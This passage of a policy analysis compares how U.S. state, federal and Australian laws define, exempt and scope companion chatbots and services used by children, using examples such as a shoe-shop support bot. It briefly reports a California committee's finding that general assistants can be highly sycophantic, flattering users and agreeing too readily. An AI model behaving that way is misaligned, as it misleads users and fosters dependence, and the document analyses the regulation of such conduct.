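In September 2026, California passed much heavier duties in Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), but the law still refers back to SB 243 for the definition of "companion chatbot". From July 2027, operators that allow children on their service will have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, limit each child by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and undergo independent audits. These duties replace the ones SB 243 imposed for known minors, such as the break reminders.

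Uncertainty about which borderline chatbots the definition covers now has more serious consequences. Under SB 243 alone, a company that wrongly thought the law didn't cover it would have failed to post some notices, report to the state and maintain a crisis protocol. Under Adam's Law, the same company could also have skipped a risk assessment, an audit and every limit on children's use.

### How the product behaves

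Under New York's 2025 law, an "AI companion" must do three things: retain information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). The definition opens with the words "designed to simulate", so the state may also have to show that the maker intended these behaviors to simulate a relationship.

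An engineer can check a product against each item on such a list, which is much harder to do with "social needs". The list also excludes many chatbots that carry little risk of emotional dependence, such as those that have no memory or never bring up the user's feelings.

The second item is the hardest to apply. Suppose a student writes that she has failed an exam, and the chatbot replies with sympathy and asks how she is feeling. She did not ask to be questioned about her feelings, but the question follows naturally from what she wrote. New York counts only questions that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt", and a company would argue that this one does not.

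Other states have adjusted the wording. An amended text of the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546*, which later became law, has much the same three behaviors but refers to questions that "suggest or concern emotional topics". Gluck and Fryc found that bills in Virginia and Tennessee dropped the emotional requirement and counted unprompted questions of any kind. That small deletion makes the definition much broader. Many assistants end an answer by offering to do more, so "Shall I turn this into a table?" could count as a sign of companionship under such a bill.

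A list of behaviors also reflects the products its drafters knew. New York's 2025 list omits flattery and a chatbot's claim to have feelings. A year later, both were among the twelve "unsafe" features in New York's second law and the fourteen things Adam's Law requires operators to try to prevent with children. The longer lists set duties rather than define companions, and they also cover content such as encouragement of self-harm, so the totals are not comparable. Still, legislators' idea of what makes a chatbot risky changed noticeably within a year. A company can also leave the scope of New York's first law by removing one behavior, because the law requires all three.

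### What the maker intended

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* would ban anyone under 18 from using AI companions. As introduced in October 2025, it defined them as chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this legislative approach as covering systems "designed or marketed" for such purposes, but the bill mentioned only design. Advertising would have been evidence of a chatbot's design, but could not by itself have brought the chatbot under the law.

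One argument for defining chatbots by their makers' intent is fairness. A strict intent test would put the duties on a company that sells companionship, which has chosen to enter a risky business, but not on a company that sells a writing tool, even if some customers confide in the tool. The test would also be fairly stable, because new techniques for building companions would not change what their makers intend.

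The GUARD Act's test was not that strict, because a product can "facilitate" emotional conversation even if no one intended it to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the bill's definitions could cover general chatbots like ChatGPT, as well as customer-service tools, search summaries and research tools. But a company that wanted to avoid the law could claim that it had designed a general assistant, and the best evidence against that claim would be in the company's own files.

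The Senate Judiciary Committee dropped the design test from the GUARD Act. The committee's vote on April 30 was unanimous, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. Coverage under the amended bill depends on what the chatbot displays to the user, not on what its maker intended. A House bill has the older "designed to" wording.

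The committee's changes also made the distinction between companions and other chatbots more important. The original bill required companies to verify the age of everyone who used an AI chatbot. The amended bill requires this only for AI companions, and it raises the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

One of the new alternatives is still very broad. It covers a chatbot that "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user" in a way that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. Whether a chatbot meets this definition therefore depends partly on what the user types. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the think tank ITIF, calls the bill "a ban to keep them off chatbots entirely". Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's sponsor, denies that it bans children from chatbots. The full Senate had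 not yet voted on the bill when ITIF criticized it in June 2026.

### General assistants that people use as companions

Many people use general assistants as friends, although the makers sell them for writing, research and homework. This is a problem for every definition of a companion chatbot, and Hawley and his critics disagree about it. If an assistant has 100 million users and 2 percent of them treat it as a companion, a law that excludes it misses 2 million people who face the risk, while a law that includes it also covers 98 million who use it for something else.

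The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in its analysis of Adam's Law, *SB 1119* (2026), that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". It noted that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had likened ChatGPT to the sentient AI in the film *Her* and announced that it could "act like a friend".

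The committee listed eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence involving teenagers or young adults. Six involved ChatGPT, and only two involved Character.AI, which the committee describes as explicitly marketed for companionship. A law limited to apps marketed as companions would therefore have missed most of these cases. The list cannot show which product is riskier per user, because the committee chose the cases as examples and ChatGPT has far more users. In some of the cases, the person allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan an attack, which has little to do with companionship.

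Adam's Law is named after the teenager in one of these cases, Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The statute does not list ChatGPT or any other product as a companion chatbot, but a company would have trouble persuading a court that the legislature meant to leave general assistants out of a law named after a ChatGPT user.

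Under California's definition, a general assistant with memory and a warm manner is very probably a companion chatbot. The definition applies to the system, not to individual conversations, so the operator owes the law's duties to every user those duties protect, including a child who only discusses algebra.

Whether New York's 2025 law covers a general assistant is much less certain. An assistant that remembers past sessions and will talk about personal matters has two of the three behaviors in the law's definition. Coverage then depends on whether it also asks unprompted questions about feelings, and whether its maker designed it to simulate a relationship. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and the maker of a general assistant would surely cite that exclusion.

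The original GUARD Act would have required similar proof about design. The amended version could cover a general assistant because of how it responds to a user in distress. A 16-year-old would then lose the whole product, including homework help, unless the company built a version for minors without the companion behavior. A ban therefore needs a more exact definition than a requirement to display a notice does.

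### What an enforcer would have to prove

Under a capability definition, product tests can provide most of the evidence. An investigator could open an account, talk to the chatbot over several evenings as a lonely user would, and save the transcripts. If the chatbot acts as a friend and resumes the relationship each evening, it is capable of doing so, even if it rarely does with other people. This kind of definition suits SB 243, which lets injured users sue, because their own chats may be the only evidence they have at the start.

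It is unclear how much prompting a fair test of a chatbot's capabilities should allow. Some general models will act as a devoted partner only if the user writes detailed instructions. SB 243 does not specify whether this behavior counts as a capability of the product or as something the user created. A drafter could settle this by basing the definition on how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use.

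Testing a chatbot for the behaviors on New York's list takes several sessions, because a tester has to return to see whether it remembers earlier conversations. One unprompted question about feelings could be chance, so an enforcer would want chat logs from many users to show a pattern. Users and their families can provide some logs. The complaint over Adam Raine's death, for instance, quotes his conversations with ChatGPT. Larger samples are on the company's servers and contain some of the most private things people write. The amended GUARD Act raises the same privacy concern, because the evidence of "emotional disclosures from the user" would be the disclosures themselves.

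Intent is easy to prove for a product marketed for companionship. An enforcer could start with the advertisements for Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, which the Assembly committee says openly market personas for friendship, romance and other social needs. For a general assistant, the useful evidence is more likely to be internal, such as product plans, the standing instructions staff give the model, or experiments on what keeps people talking. Public remarks like Altman's also help, but a careful company will avoid making them.

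Such documents sometimes leak. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* describes internal Meta documents that reportedly showed the company's chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. A legal order is a more dependable way to obtain this kind of information. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information on how they measure, test and monitor possible harm to children and teenagers, according to a staff summary for the Oregon Legislature.

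The original GUARD Act expressly gave the US Attorney General the power to subpoena documents. The Senate committee removed that clause along with the design test. The committee's new definition depends less on internal documents, and the government could still demand them after filing a lawsuit. A legislature that keeps an intent test should let the enforcer get documents before suing, because the enforcer may otherwise never learn enough to sue.

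### Covering any public chatbot

Some states avoid the problem by not requiring companionship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, put Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in this group, and Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut. These laws cover any conversational AI service that is open to the general public and primarily simulates human conversation. The states seem to have borrowed from each other, since Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (Idaho Legislature, 2026) closely follows Nebraska's law, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

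These laws clearly cover general assistants, and an enforcer does not have to prove anything about friendship, memory or intent. The word "primarily" still leaves some doubt about products in which conversation is only one part, such as a shopping site with a chat window. The bigger problem is that the laws cover too many products, and how much that matters depends on the duties they impose. Telling users that they are talking to a machine, or referring someone who mentions suicide to a crisis line, makes sense for almost any chatbot, but a two-hour daily limit makes little sense for a programming assistant. Heim and Koessler's advice about compute, that a crude trigger should bring only light duties, applies here too.

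New York's second law has a broad scope but narrow prohibitions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to "covered AI companions", which despite the name include any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The behaviors that defined a companion in 2025 largely reappear as things a chatbot must not do with minors. The twelve unsafe features include asking unprompted emotional questions and using personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

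This reverses the effect of the list. Under the 2025 law, a chatbot missing one of the three behaviors was not a companion, while under the 2026 law, a chatbot with any one of the twelve features breaks the rules for minors. Children can still use an assistant for homework as long as it does not act as a companion. The attorney general can use regulations to add other features that simulate companionship, which partly solves the problem of lists going out of date.

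Connecticut also put the detail in the prohibition. Tobey and colleagues explain that companies there may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Companies can less easily dispute that the law covers them, but they still have to work out what a chatbot with unpredictable output might do.

New York's approach shifts some of the vagueness from which chatbots the law covers to what they may do. The features it treats as unsafe include "flattery or sycophancy" and outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". A company knows that the law covers its assistant, but may not know whether praising a child's essay breaks it. Civil penalties run to $25,000 per violation, and Levy reports that the state could also have a chatbot shut down.

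A definition this broad also covers a bank's help bot or a company's internal search tool, so the drafter has to use exemptions to exclude them. Of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, only Hawaii's has no exemption for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

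## Writing the exemptions

Broad chatbot definitions also cover many products that few people worry about. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that California's SB 243 likely covers any system that can hold a conversation over several turns and show human-like qualities when a user prompts it to. Most legislatures have kept a fairly broad definition and listed the products they exempt.

### The usual list

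SB 243's list of exemptions grew in the legislature. California Senate and Assembly analyses describe earlier versions with a single exemption, for bots "used only for customer service purposes". The signed law also exempts bots used only for a company's operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical assistance, and it separately exempts video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. Because Adam's Law borrows SB 243's definition, these exemptions probably apply there too.

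Other states have similar lists. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), most of the enacted laws exempt customer service and commerce tools, workplace and research tools, companies' internal systems, tools for software developers, virtual assistants, and AI features inside games or other software. Gluck and Fryc found that bills modeled on the federal GUARD Act also commonly exempt systems that give only "contextualized replies" on narrow topics. A museum's guide to its own collection would be an example.

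Some exemptions come with conditions. Under SB 243, a game character is exempt only if it sticks to the game and "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct". "Cannot" means that a studio has to block those topics, not just discourage them. But if a player writes that he wants to die and the character gives him the number of a crisis line, the character has arguably discussed self-harm, so a cautious studio might make it change the subject instead. The drafter could have prevented this by allowing crisis referrals.

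A voice assistant is exempt only if it is a stand-alone device, does not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and does not produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A kitchen speaker that sets timers meets these conditions, but it could lose the exemption if a software update lets it remember conversations. A voice assistant on a phone is not exempt because it is not a stand-alone device. The condition about emotional responses is hard to apply because many ordinary outputs, such as a good joke, can elicit them.

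The customer service exemption has no such list of forbidden topics. Its only limit is the word "only".

### One shop bot under different wordings

Suppose an online shoe shop has a support bot that tracks parcels and handles returns. The bot also asks customers how their day is going and remembers the answers. It has 100,000 conversations a month, and 3,000 of them are mostly personal, because some customers have started coming back just to talk.

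A law might exempt a type of product, such as "customer service chatbots". Most people would put the shop's bot in that category, so it would be exempt whatever it talked about. The shop could work this out before launch, but the bot would stay exempt even if the evening conversations became the main reason people used it.

SB 243 and Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, use the phrase "used only for" instead. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists customer service, productivity, education and in-game chats among the exempt uses in Washington. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* emphasizes "only" and warns that the phrase leaves room for interpretation. VonCannon and colleagues thought that SB 243 could cover even a bot used mainly for customer service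 if it offers ongoing dialogue, personalized recommendations or emotional support. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* lists customer service chatbots among its examples of those the law covers.

The shop could reply that small talk is part of customer service, as it is for a human sales assistant. That argument works for a friendly greeting but is weak for a customer who returns every night. The shop could also argue that it uses the bot only for service, whatever its customers do with it. SB 243 does not specify whose use counts.

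Without the exemption, the law would cover the bot only if it also met the definition of a companion chatbot. It probably would, because it remembers people and asks about their lives. The shop would then need a suicide-prevention protocol and, from July 2027, would have to report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Its website would also have to carry a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A customer injured by violations could claim at least $1,000 for each.

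A "primary purpose" exemption would cover the shop's bot, since 97 percent of its conversations are about shoes. This is more sensible for the shop, but a customer in one of the other 3,000 conversations could mention suicide to a bot with no protocol for it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many bills do not specify whether a primary purpose is enough. Whether it is enough matters more for general assistants than for shops, because the assistants' makers could claim a primary-purpose exemption for productivity tools, as they could under New York's 2025 law. An exemption meant for office software could then cover the products that most concerned California's legislators.

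An exemption based on company size depends on which business uses the bot, so a family business would be exempt and a national chain would not, even if they rented the same bot from the same supplier. The five-person company behind the companion app described at the start would also be exempt. Company size, like the revenue tests for frontier developers, mainly shows what a company can afford.

| Exemption | Shop's bot | Large general assistant | Likely dispute |
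|---|---|---|---|
| Product type: "customer service chatbots" | Exempt | Covered | Which products belong to the type |
| "Used only for" customer service | Probably covered | Covered | Whether small talk is service, and whose use counts |
| "Primary purpose" is customer service or productivity | Exempt | Possibly exempt | How to measure purpose |
| Company size | Depends on the shop | Covered | Which affiliates' revenue counts |
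| Primary purpose is customer service, with a limit on personal dialogue | Covered until the shop turns off the personal chat | Covered | When a dialogue becomes personal |

The last row combines a purpose test with a condition like the one for game characters, and seems the best choice for a law about emotional dependence. The shop can regain its exemption by removing the memory and the personal questions, which it does not need to sell shoes. An investigator can check that they are gone by talking to the bot. The drafter still has to allow for ordinary courtesy and crisis referrals. In the United States, conditions about what a chatbot may discuss also carry some constitutional risk, because exemptions based on subject matter have helped make other laws content-based.

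### How Australia decides a service's purpose

A primary-purpose exemption needs a method for identifying the purpose. Australia had to develop a method for its social media law, which passed in November 2024 and took effect on December 10, 2025. The law requires "age-restricted social media platforms" to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts.

A service can be such a platform only if its sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is to enable online social interaction between two or more users. It must also let users post material and connect or interact with each other. An older Australian definition of social media required social interaction to be the sole or primary purpose, so the new test covers more services.

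The Australian Government's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025) then exclude eight classes of service. Six of them must have one of these as their sole or primary purpose:

- messaging, email, or voice or video calls
- online games played with other users
- sharing information about products or services, such as reviews
- professional networking or development
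- education
- health

The other two classes are services for communication between schools and families, and services for communication between health care providers and patients. That communication need only be a significant purpose of the service.

The law therefore applies two tests of purpose, and the test for exemption is usually stricter than the test for coverage. A multiplayer game with a busy chat meets the coverage test if socializing is a significant purpose, but the Rules exempt it if its primary purpose is play. A social network that also offers a few games remains covered.

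In the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025), the government gave more weight to a service's features and actual use than to its stated aims, partly to deter companies from adding a function just to qualify for an exclusion. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, turned this approach into questions in *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform*. One is whether people would still use the service if it lost its social features. Others concern the share of users who use those features, the time they spend on them and the resources the company puts into them. No fixed percentage determines whether social interaction is a significant purpose of a service, and a company that is unsure should presume that it is.

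In the shoe shop example, customer service is clearly the primary purpose under the removal question, because nearly all customers would still track their parcels without the personal chat. Whether companionship is also a significant purpose is less clear. It accounts for only three percent of conversations, but eSafety contrasts "significant" with "merely incidental", and use by customers who come back every evening is more than incidental. If a law uses both tests, most disputes will probably be about the word "significant".

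### The exemption YouTube almost got

The draft Rules would have exempted YouTube by name. During consultations with 104 stakeholders in early 2025, some objected that this would create significant competition problems. On June 19 the eSafety Commissioner advised the government to remove the YouTube exemption and not to name any other service. The government agreed, and the final Rules, dated July 29, 2025, exempt only classes of service.

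Naming a product in an exemption gives its maker certainty, but the exemption stays the same when the product changes, and rivals with similar features don't get it. A class exemption based on purpose can cover one of a company's products but not another. The Australian Government expected YouTube Kids to fall outside the law because it works more like a streaming service and lacks YouTube's interactive features. The law restricts only having an account, so children can still watch YouTube without one.

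The consultation shows how exemptions attract lobbying. Some participants asked for exclusions for professional training, product reviews and technical support, and the final Rules exclude all three. Such requests can be reasonable, because the government thought these services posed limited risks and excluding them meant fewer people would face age checks. But once a law exempts some services, companies just outside the exemption have a reason to ask for one too. Lobbying may also explain why SB 243's list of exemptions grew, although legislators could have noticed more harmless products on their own.

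Others proposed excluding any service with good enough safety features. The Commissioner similarly suggested basing exclusions on both a service's purpose and its risk of harm. The government left that idea to a review due within two years of the law's start. Such an exclusion would give companies a reason to make their products safer, whereas a test based only on purpose excludes a game however unsafe it is for children. The government stressed that it was not endorsing the excluded services as safe.

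### Disputes over the Australian boundary

In March 2026 the government added another condition. *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026) explains that the law now covers a service only if it recommends material based on account information or offers logged-in users at least one of three features: an endless feed, feedback such as counts of likes, or content that disappears after a time. A feature counts even if it is off by default. The condition took effect on March 26 but did not change which ten platforms the Commissioner considered covered. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) lists them as Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch.

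The 2025 exclusions kept Discord, WhatsApp, Roblox and Google Classroom outside the law, according to the Australian Government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools*. Discord's exclusion shows how hard the boundary is to predict. Under the government's guidance, a service with public chat rooms or forum channels is unlikely to have messaging as its primary purpose, yet Discord hosts many such channels.

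Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, are challenging the law in Australia's High Court. They mainly argue that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit also argues that the law should not apply to it because it does not rely on networks of friends (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). That argument looks weak under the regulator's reading, in which joining a community or reacting to a stranger's post counts as social interaction. The new condition also covers displays of "upvotes", the votes that rank posts on Reddit.

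Reddit's lawyer made a stronger point about the exclusions when he told the court that the law failed to restrict other services where cyberbullying takes place, such as gaming websites. The government answers in the Explanatory Statement that the law is aimed at addictive design, and that games already have age classifications and parental controls. An exemption is easier to defend when another law covers the remaining risk, and the Commissioner has since used other powers to demand that Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam explain how they deal with grooming and cyberbullying.

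The court heard the case on November 3 and 4, 2026, and adjourned without setting a date for its ruling, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). The law remains in force, with a maximum fine of A$99 million, double the original. Studies have found that most Australians under 16 still use social media, so a settled list of covered services has not been enough to make the law effective.

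### Where Australia puts AI chatbots

The minimum-age law was not written for chatbots and covers only services with social interaction between at least two users. An app in which each person talks only to an AI therefore probably falls outside it, however addictive the app is. A social network with a built-in chatbot is covered because its human users interact with each other.

Australia covers chatbots in a separate law, the Digital Duty of Care, which Parliament passed in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). It applies to social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. It therefore covers games, which the minimum-age law excludes.

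Before the bill passed the House of Representatives in October, the government accepted independent member Kate Chaney's amendment adding some chatbot behavior to the bill's list of harms. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

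Like New York's second chatbot law, the House's wording spells out the duty in detail, which reduces the need for exemptions. The shoe shop would have to make sure that no child came to depend on its bot in place of other people, which would take most shops little work. It would not have to prove that the bot is a customer service tool.

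## Covering services that children use

Many laws that protect children online cover services based on who uses them, but they differ in how much a company has to know about its users. Under the narrowest standard, a company has duties only if it actually knows that a user is a child. Under the broadest, a company has duties if it could reasonably expect children to use the service, even if it has never identified a child user. The age limit also varies, from under 13 in the main federal law to under 18 in California.

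### Actual knowledge

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law from 1998, restricts how online services collect personal information from children under 13, usually by requiring a parent's consent. The rule that implements it applies to services "directed to children" and to any operator with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information.

A company that never asks its users' ages may never know that some are children. The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, guidance from the FTC, which enforces COPPA, explains that the duties apply when a company collects information establishing that a visitor is under 13. Asking for a birth date can therefore create duties that a company avoids by not asking. SB 243 has the same weakness because its break reminders are for users the company knows are minors.

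California's Digital Age Assurance Act gives companies this knowledge whether or not they want it. From January 1, 2027, a phone or computer's operating system has to request the age of the device's main user when someone sets up an account. It then sends apps a signal showing which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Developers have to request this signal when someone downloads and launches their app. In the amended text published by CalMatters (2026), a developer that receives a signal is "deemed to have actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. A developer that has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different has to use that instead.

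A law that requires actual knowledge will therefore cover many more children in California without a change in wording, though it will still miss some. The age is whatever the account holder enters, and it describes the device's main user, who may not be the person using it at the time. The signal also depends on the child using an app. An earlier version of the amendment would have sent it to browser companies and website operators too, but the final version does not, so a teenager who only opens a chatbot in a laptop's browser may produce no signal.

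### Services directed to children

COPPA also applies to services "directed to children", whether or not the operator knows that a particular user is a child. A service meets this definition if it, or a portion of it, is "targeted to children". The rule's text, as reproduced by the compliance company Clym, lists factors the FTC considers, including the subject matter, visual content, music, age of models, and use of animated characters or "child-oriented activities and incentives". The FTC also considers the language, the advertising, and evidence of the actual and intended audience. In 2025 it added examples of the audience evidence it may consider.

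Most of these factors describe a service that looks made for children, such as a toy company's games site, and fit a service built for everyone much less well. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the FTC does not consider a service directed to children just because some children visit it. COPPA then applies only if the company has actual knowledge of a child's age.

COPPA also has a category for "mixed audience" services, which target children but not as their main audience. These services can ask all visitors their age in a neutral way and apply the children's rules only to those under 13. A service aimed mainly at children has to treat every visitor as a child.

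### Services that children can be expected to use

Ohio's social media law of 2023 goes further. It covers a service that "targets" children under 16 or "is reasonably anticipated to be accessed by" them. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a federal appeals court decision that allowed the law to stand, gives the eleven factors for deciding whether a service meets this standard:

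- subject matter
- language
- design elements
- visual content
- cartoon-style characters, and activities or rewards meant for children
- music and other sound
- how old the models are
- celebrities who are children themselves or are popular with them
- advertisements
- empirical evidence about who makes up the audience
- evidence about the intended audience

The list closely resembles COPPA's, but Ohio uses it to answer a broader question, because a service can expect children to use it even if nobody designed it for them. The factors are also optional, and the law does not specify how many are enough or how to weigh them. A company with a mostly adult audience and a cartoon mascot would have to guess whether the law covers it. If it guessed wrong and entered into contracts with children without parental consent, the fines could reach $310,000 after 100 days. The maximum daily fine starts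 at $1,000, then rises to $5,000 after 60 days and $10,000 after 90.

Ohio's law covers a service only if it also lets users interact socially, create a profile, build a list of connections and post content that others can see. Without these feature requirements, the law's broad standard would cover much of the internet.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act has no such limit on the type of service. It covers businesses whose online service, product or feature is "likely to be accessed by children" under 18. The legislature passed the original version in 2022 and modeled it on a British code, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026). Courts blocked parts of it, and AB 2246, signed in September 2026, replaces it from January 1, 2027. The new text, published by CalMatters (2026), keeps the six indicators of whether children are likely to use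 a service.

| Indicator | What makes the service "likely to be accessed by children" | What the company has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is "directed to children" as COPPA defines that | Mostly design and content |
| B | Reliable evidence about the audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it | Audience data |
| C | It has advertisements marketed to children | Content of the advertisements |
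| D | It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a service that meets B | Similarity to the other service, and that service's audience |
| E | It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music and "celebrities who appeal to children" | Design and content |
| F | Internal company research shows that children are a significant amount of the audience | The company's own audience research |

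The statute does not specify how many indicators a service must meet. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a case about the original version, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, concluded that any one is enough. Indicator D supports this reading, since it covers services similar to those that meet B and would add nothing if B alone were not enough. The court also pointed out that if a service had to meet all six, a company with strong internal evidence of child users could avoid coverage by disputing the outside evidence.

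### Audience data or design

What a company has to check depends on whether an indicator concerns the service's audience or its design. For indicators B and F, the company looks at who uses the service, and the Ninth Circuit noted that online businesses often already have this data. If enough children use the service, the law covers it, and the company doesn't have to assess whether its music or cartoons appeal to them. California gave Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo as examples of services that children could use whether or not they have content made for children. The court had no evidence of how many children actually use them.

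A new service has no audience to measure, so before launch its developer must rely mainly on the design indicators and on comparison with similar services. Indicator E is very broad, because music and games interest most adults as well as children. It is also unclear whether the words "who appeal to children" limit all the examples or only the celebrities. If they limit only the celebrities, a crossword app for retired people might count because it is a game.

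The audience indicators are also harder for companies to avoid by redesigning a service. A budgeting app could drop a cartoon mascot to avoid indicator E, but that would not help under indicator B if thousands of 16-year-olds kept using the app. The audience indicators more closely reflect which services children use. However, a company's status can change without any decision on its part, for example if the budgeting app suddenly becomes popular in high schools.

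The audience indicators also contain no number. "Significant" could mean a large number of children or a large share of all users, and a service with 100 million users could have 2 million children who make up only 2 percent of its audience. Florida's social media law sets a percentage instead. A company that does no research on its users' ages can't meet indicator F, though indicator B partly makes up for this by allowing evidence from other sources.

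Audience data is the better main test for established services, and design can serve as a test for new ones. A law that relies on design indicators is also more open to the objection that it is content-based.

### Covering the service or the individual child

A law can cover a service because children use it, or it can cover services on some other basis and impose duties only toward users who are children. California's SB 976, a 2024 law on personalized social media feeds, takes the second approach. Its scope depends on whether a platform has an "addictive feed", which Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* defines, with some exceptions, as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts and other media based on information about the viewer. A platform with such a feed can be covered even if almost all its users are adults, but it can keep showing the feed to those adults.

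The effect on adults depends on how the law treats a user whose age is unknown. According to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*, until the end of 2026 a platform may provide the feed unless it has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. From January 1, 2027, it must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". In both periods, a platform may provide the feed to a minor if a parent consents.

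Suppose a platform has 10 million users in California. It knows that 6 million are adults and 1 million are minors, but it does not know the ages of the other 3 million. In 2026 it can show the feed to 9 million people without asking any parents. In 2027 it can show the feed to only 6 million, until it determines the ages of the rest or obtains parental consent. The scope clause is the same in both years, but the change in the knowledge standard moves the 3 million users of unknown age from the adult group to the child group.

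Not all of those adults would have to upload an identity document. Under rules proposed in the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, a platform could normally rely on a signal from the user's device that the user is an adult. Without a signal, the platform would have to use a "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" method of age assurance and publish a report on how it does so. SB 976 itself requires the platform to delete the information it collects as soon as it has determined the user's age, unless another law requires the platform to keep that information.

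Another new California law, AB 1709, treats users differently by age. From 2027, platforms that offer an addictive feed as a significant part of their service can't let users under 16 access features such as the feed or autoplay, according to Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*, a tracker of child safety laws. They can still give those users accounts without such features.

The Design Code Act combines the approaches. It covers a whole service if children are likely to use it, but the business can then choose between estimating users' ages and giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children. Adults would lose little if it chose to protect everyone. Their privacy settings would be high by default, and the business could not collect information it didn't need to provide the service. Businesses that make money from that information would lose the most.

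Adam's Law gives chatbot operators a similar choice, but protecting everyone would restrict adults much more. The version published by CalMatters (2026) requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to apply the main protections for children to all users. Under the second option, the chatbot would by default forget earlier conversations, stop after an hour and allow only two hours of use a day. The operator could change those settings for an adult only once it had actual knowledge that the user was not a child. Most makers of general assistants will surely choose to determine ages instead, so adults will in practice face an age check, or at least have the operator rely on the age signal from their device.

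A law that applies only to known children avoids restricting adults but fails to protect children whose ages the company does not know. The best compromise is to decide for each duty whether it should cover every user or only known children. SB 243 requires a suicide protocol for every user, which barely affects adults and protects a child even if the company has the wrong age. Time limits and restrictions on memory change the product much more, so companies need to know which users are children before applying them.

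### A general assistant with an age limit

The makers of general assistants usually set a minimum age in their terms of use, such as 13 or 18. Many teenagers use these products. In the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used AI chatbots, and about three in ten used one every day. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, at 59 percent, while 9 percent used Character.AI. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72 percent of the same age group had used an AI companion at least once. That figure is higher partly because it includes people who tried one and stopped, so evidence about who uses a service depends heavily on how the survey questions are worded.

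Consider two similar assistants, one with a minimum age of 13 and the other 18. In both, each person talks only to the AI, and both meet California's definition of a companion chatbot.

| Law | Minimum age of 13 | Minimum age of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Applies to users the company knows are under 13 | Same |
| Ohio's social media law | Does not apply, because users don't interact with each other | Same |
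| SB 976 | Does not apply without a feed of users' media | Same |
| California Design Code | Very probably applies | Probably applies if many teenagers use it or a similar assistant |
| Adam's Law | Full duties | Mainly age assurance, if the company keeps children out |

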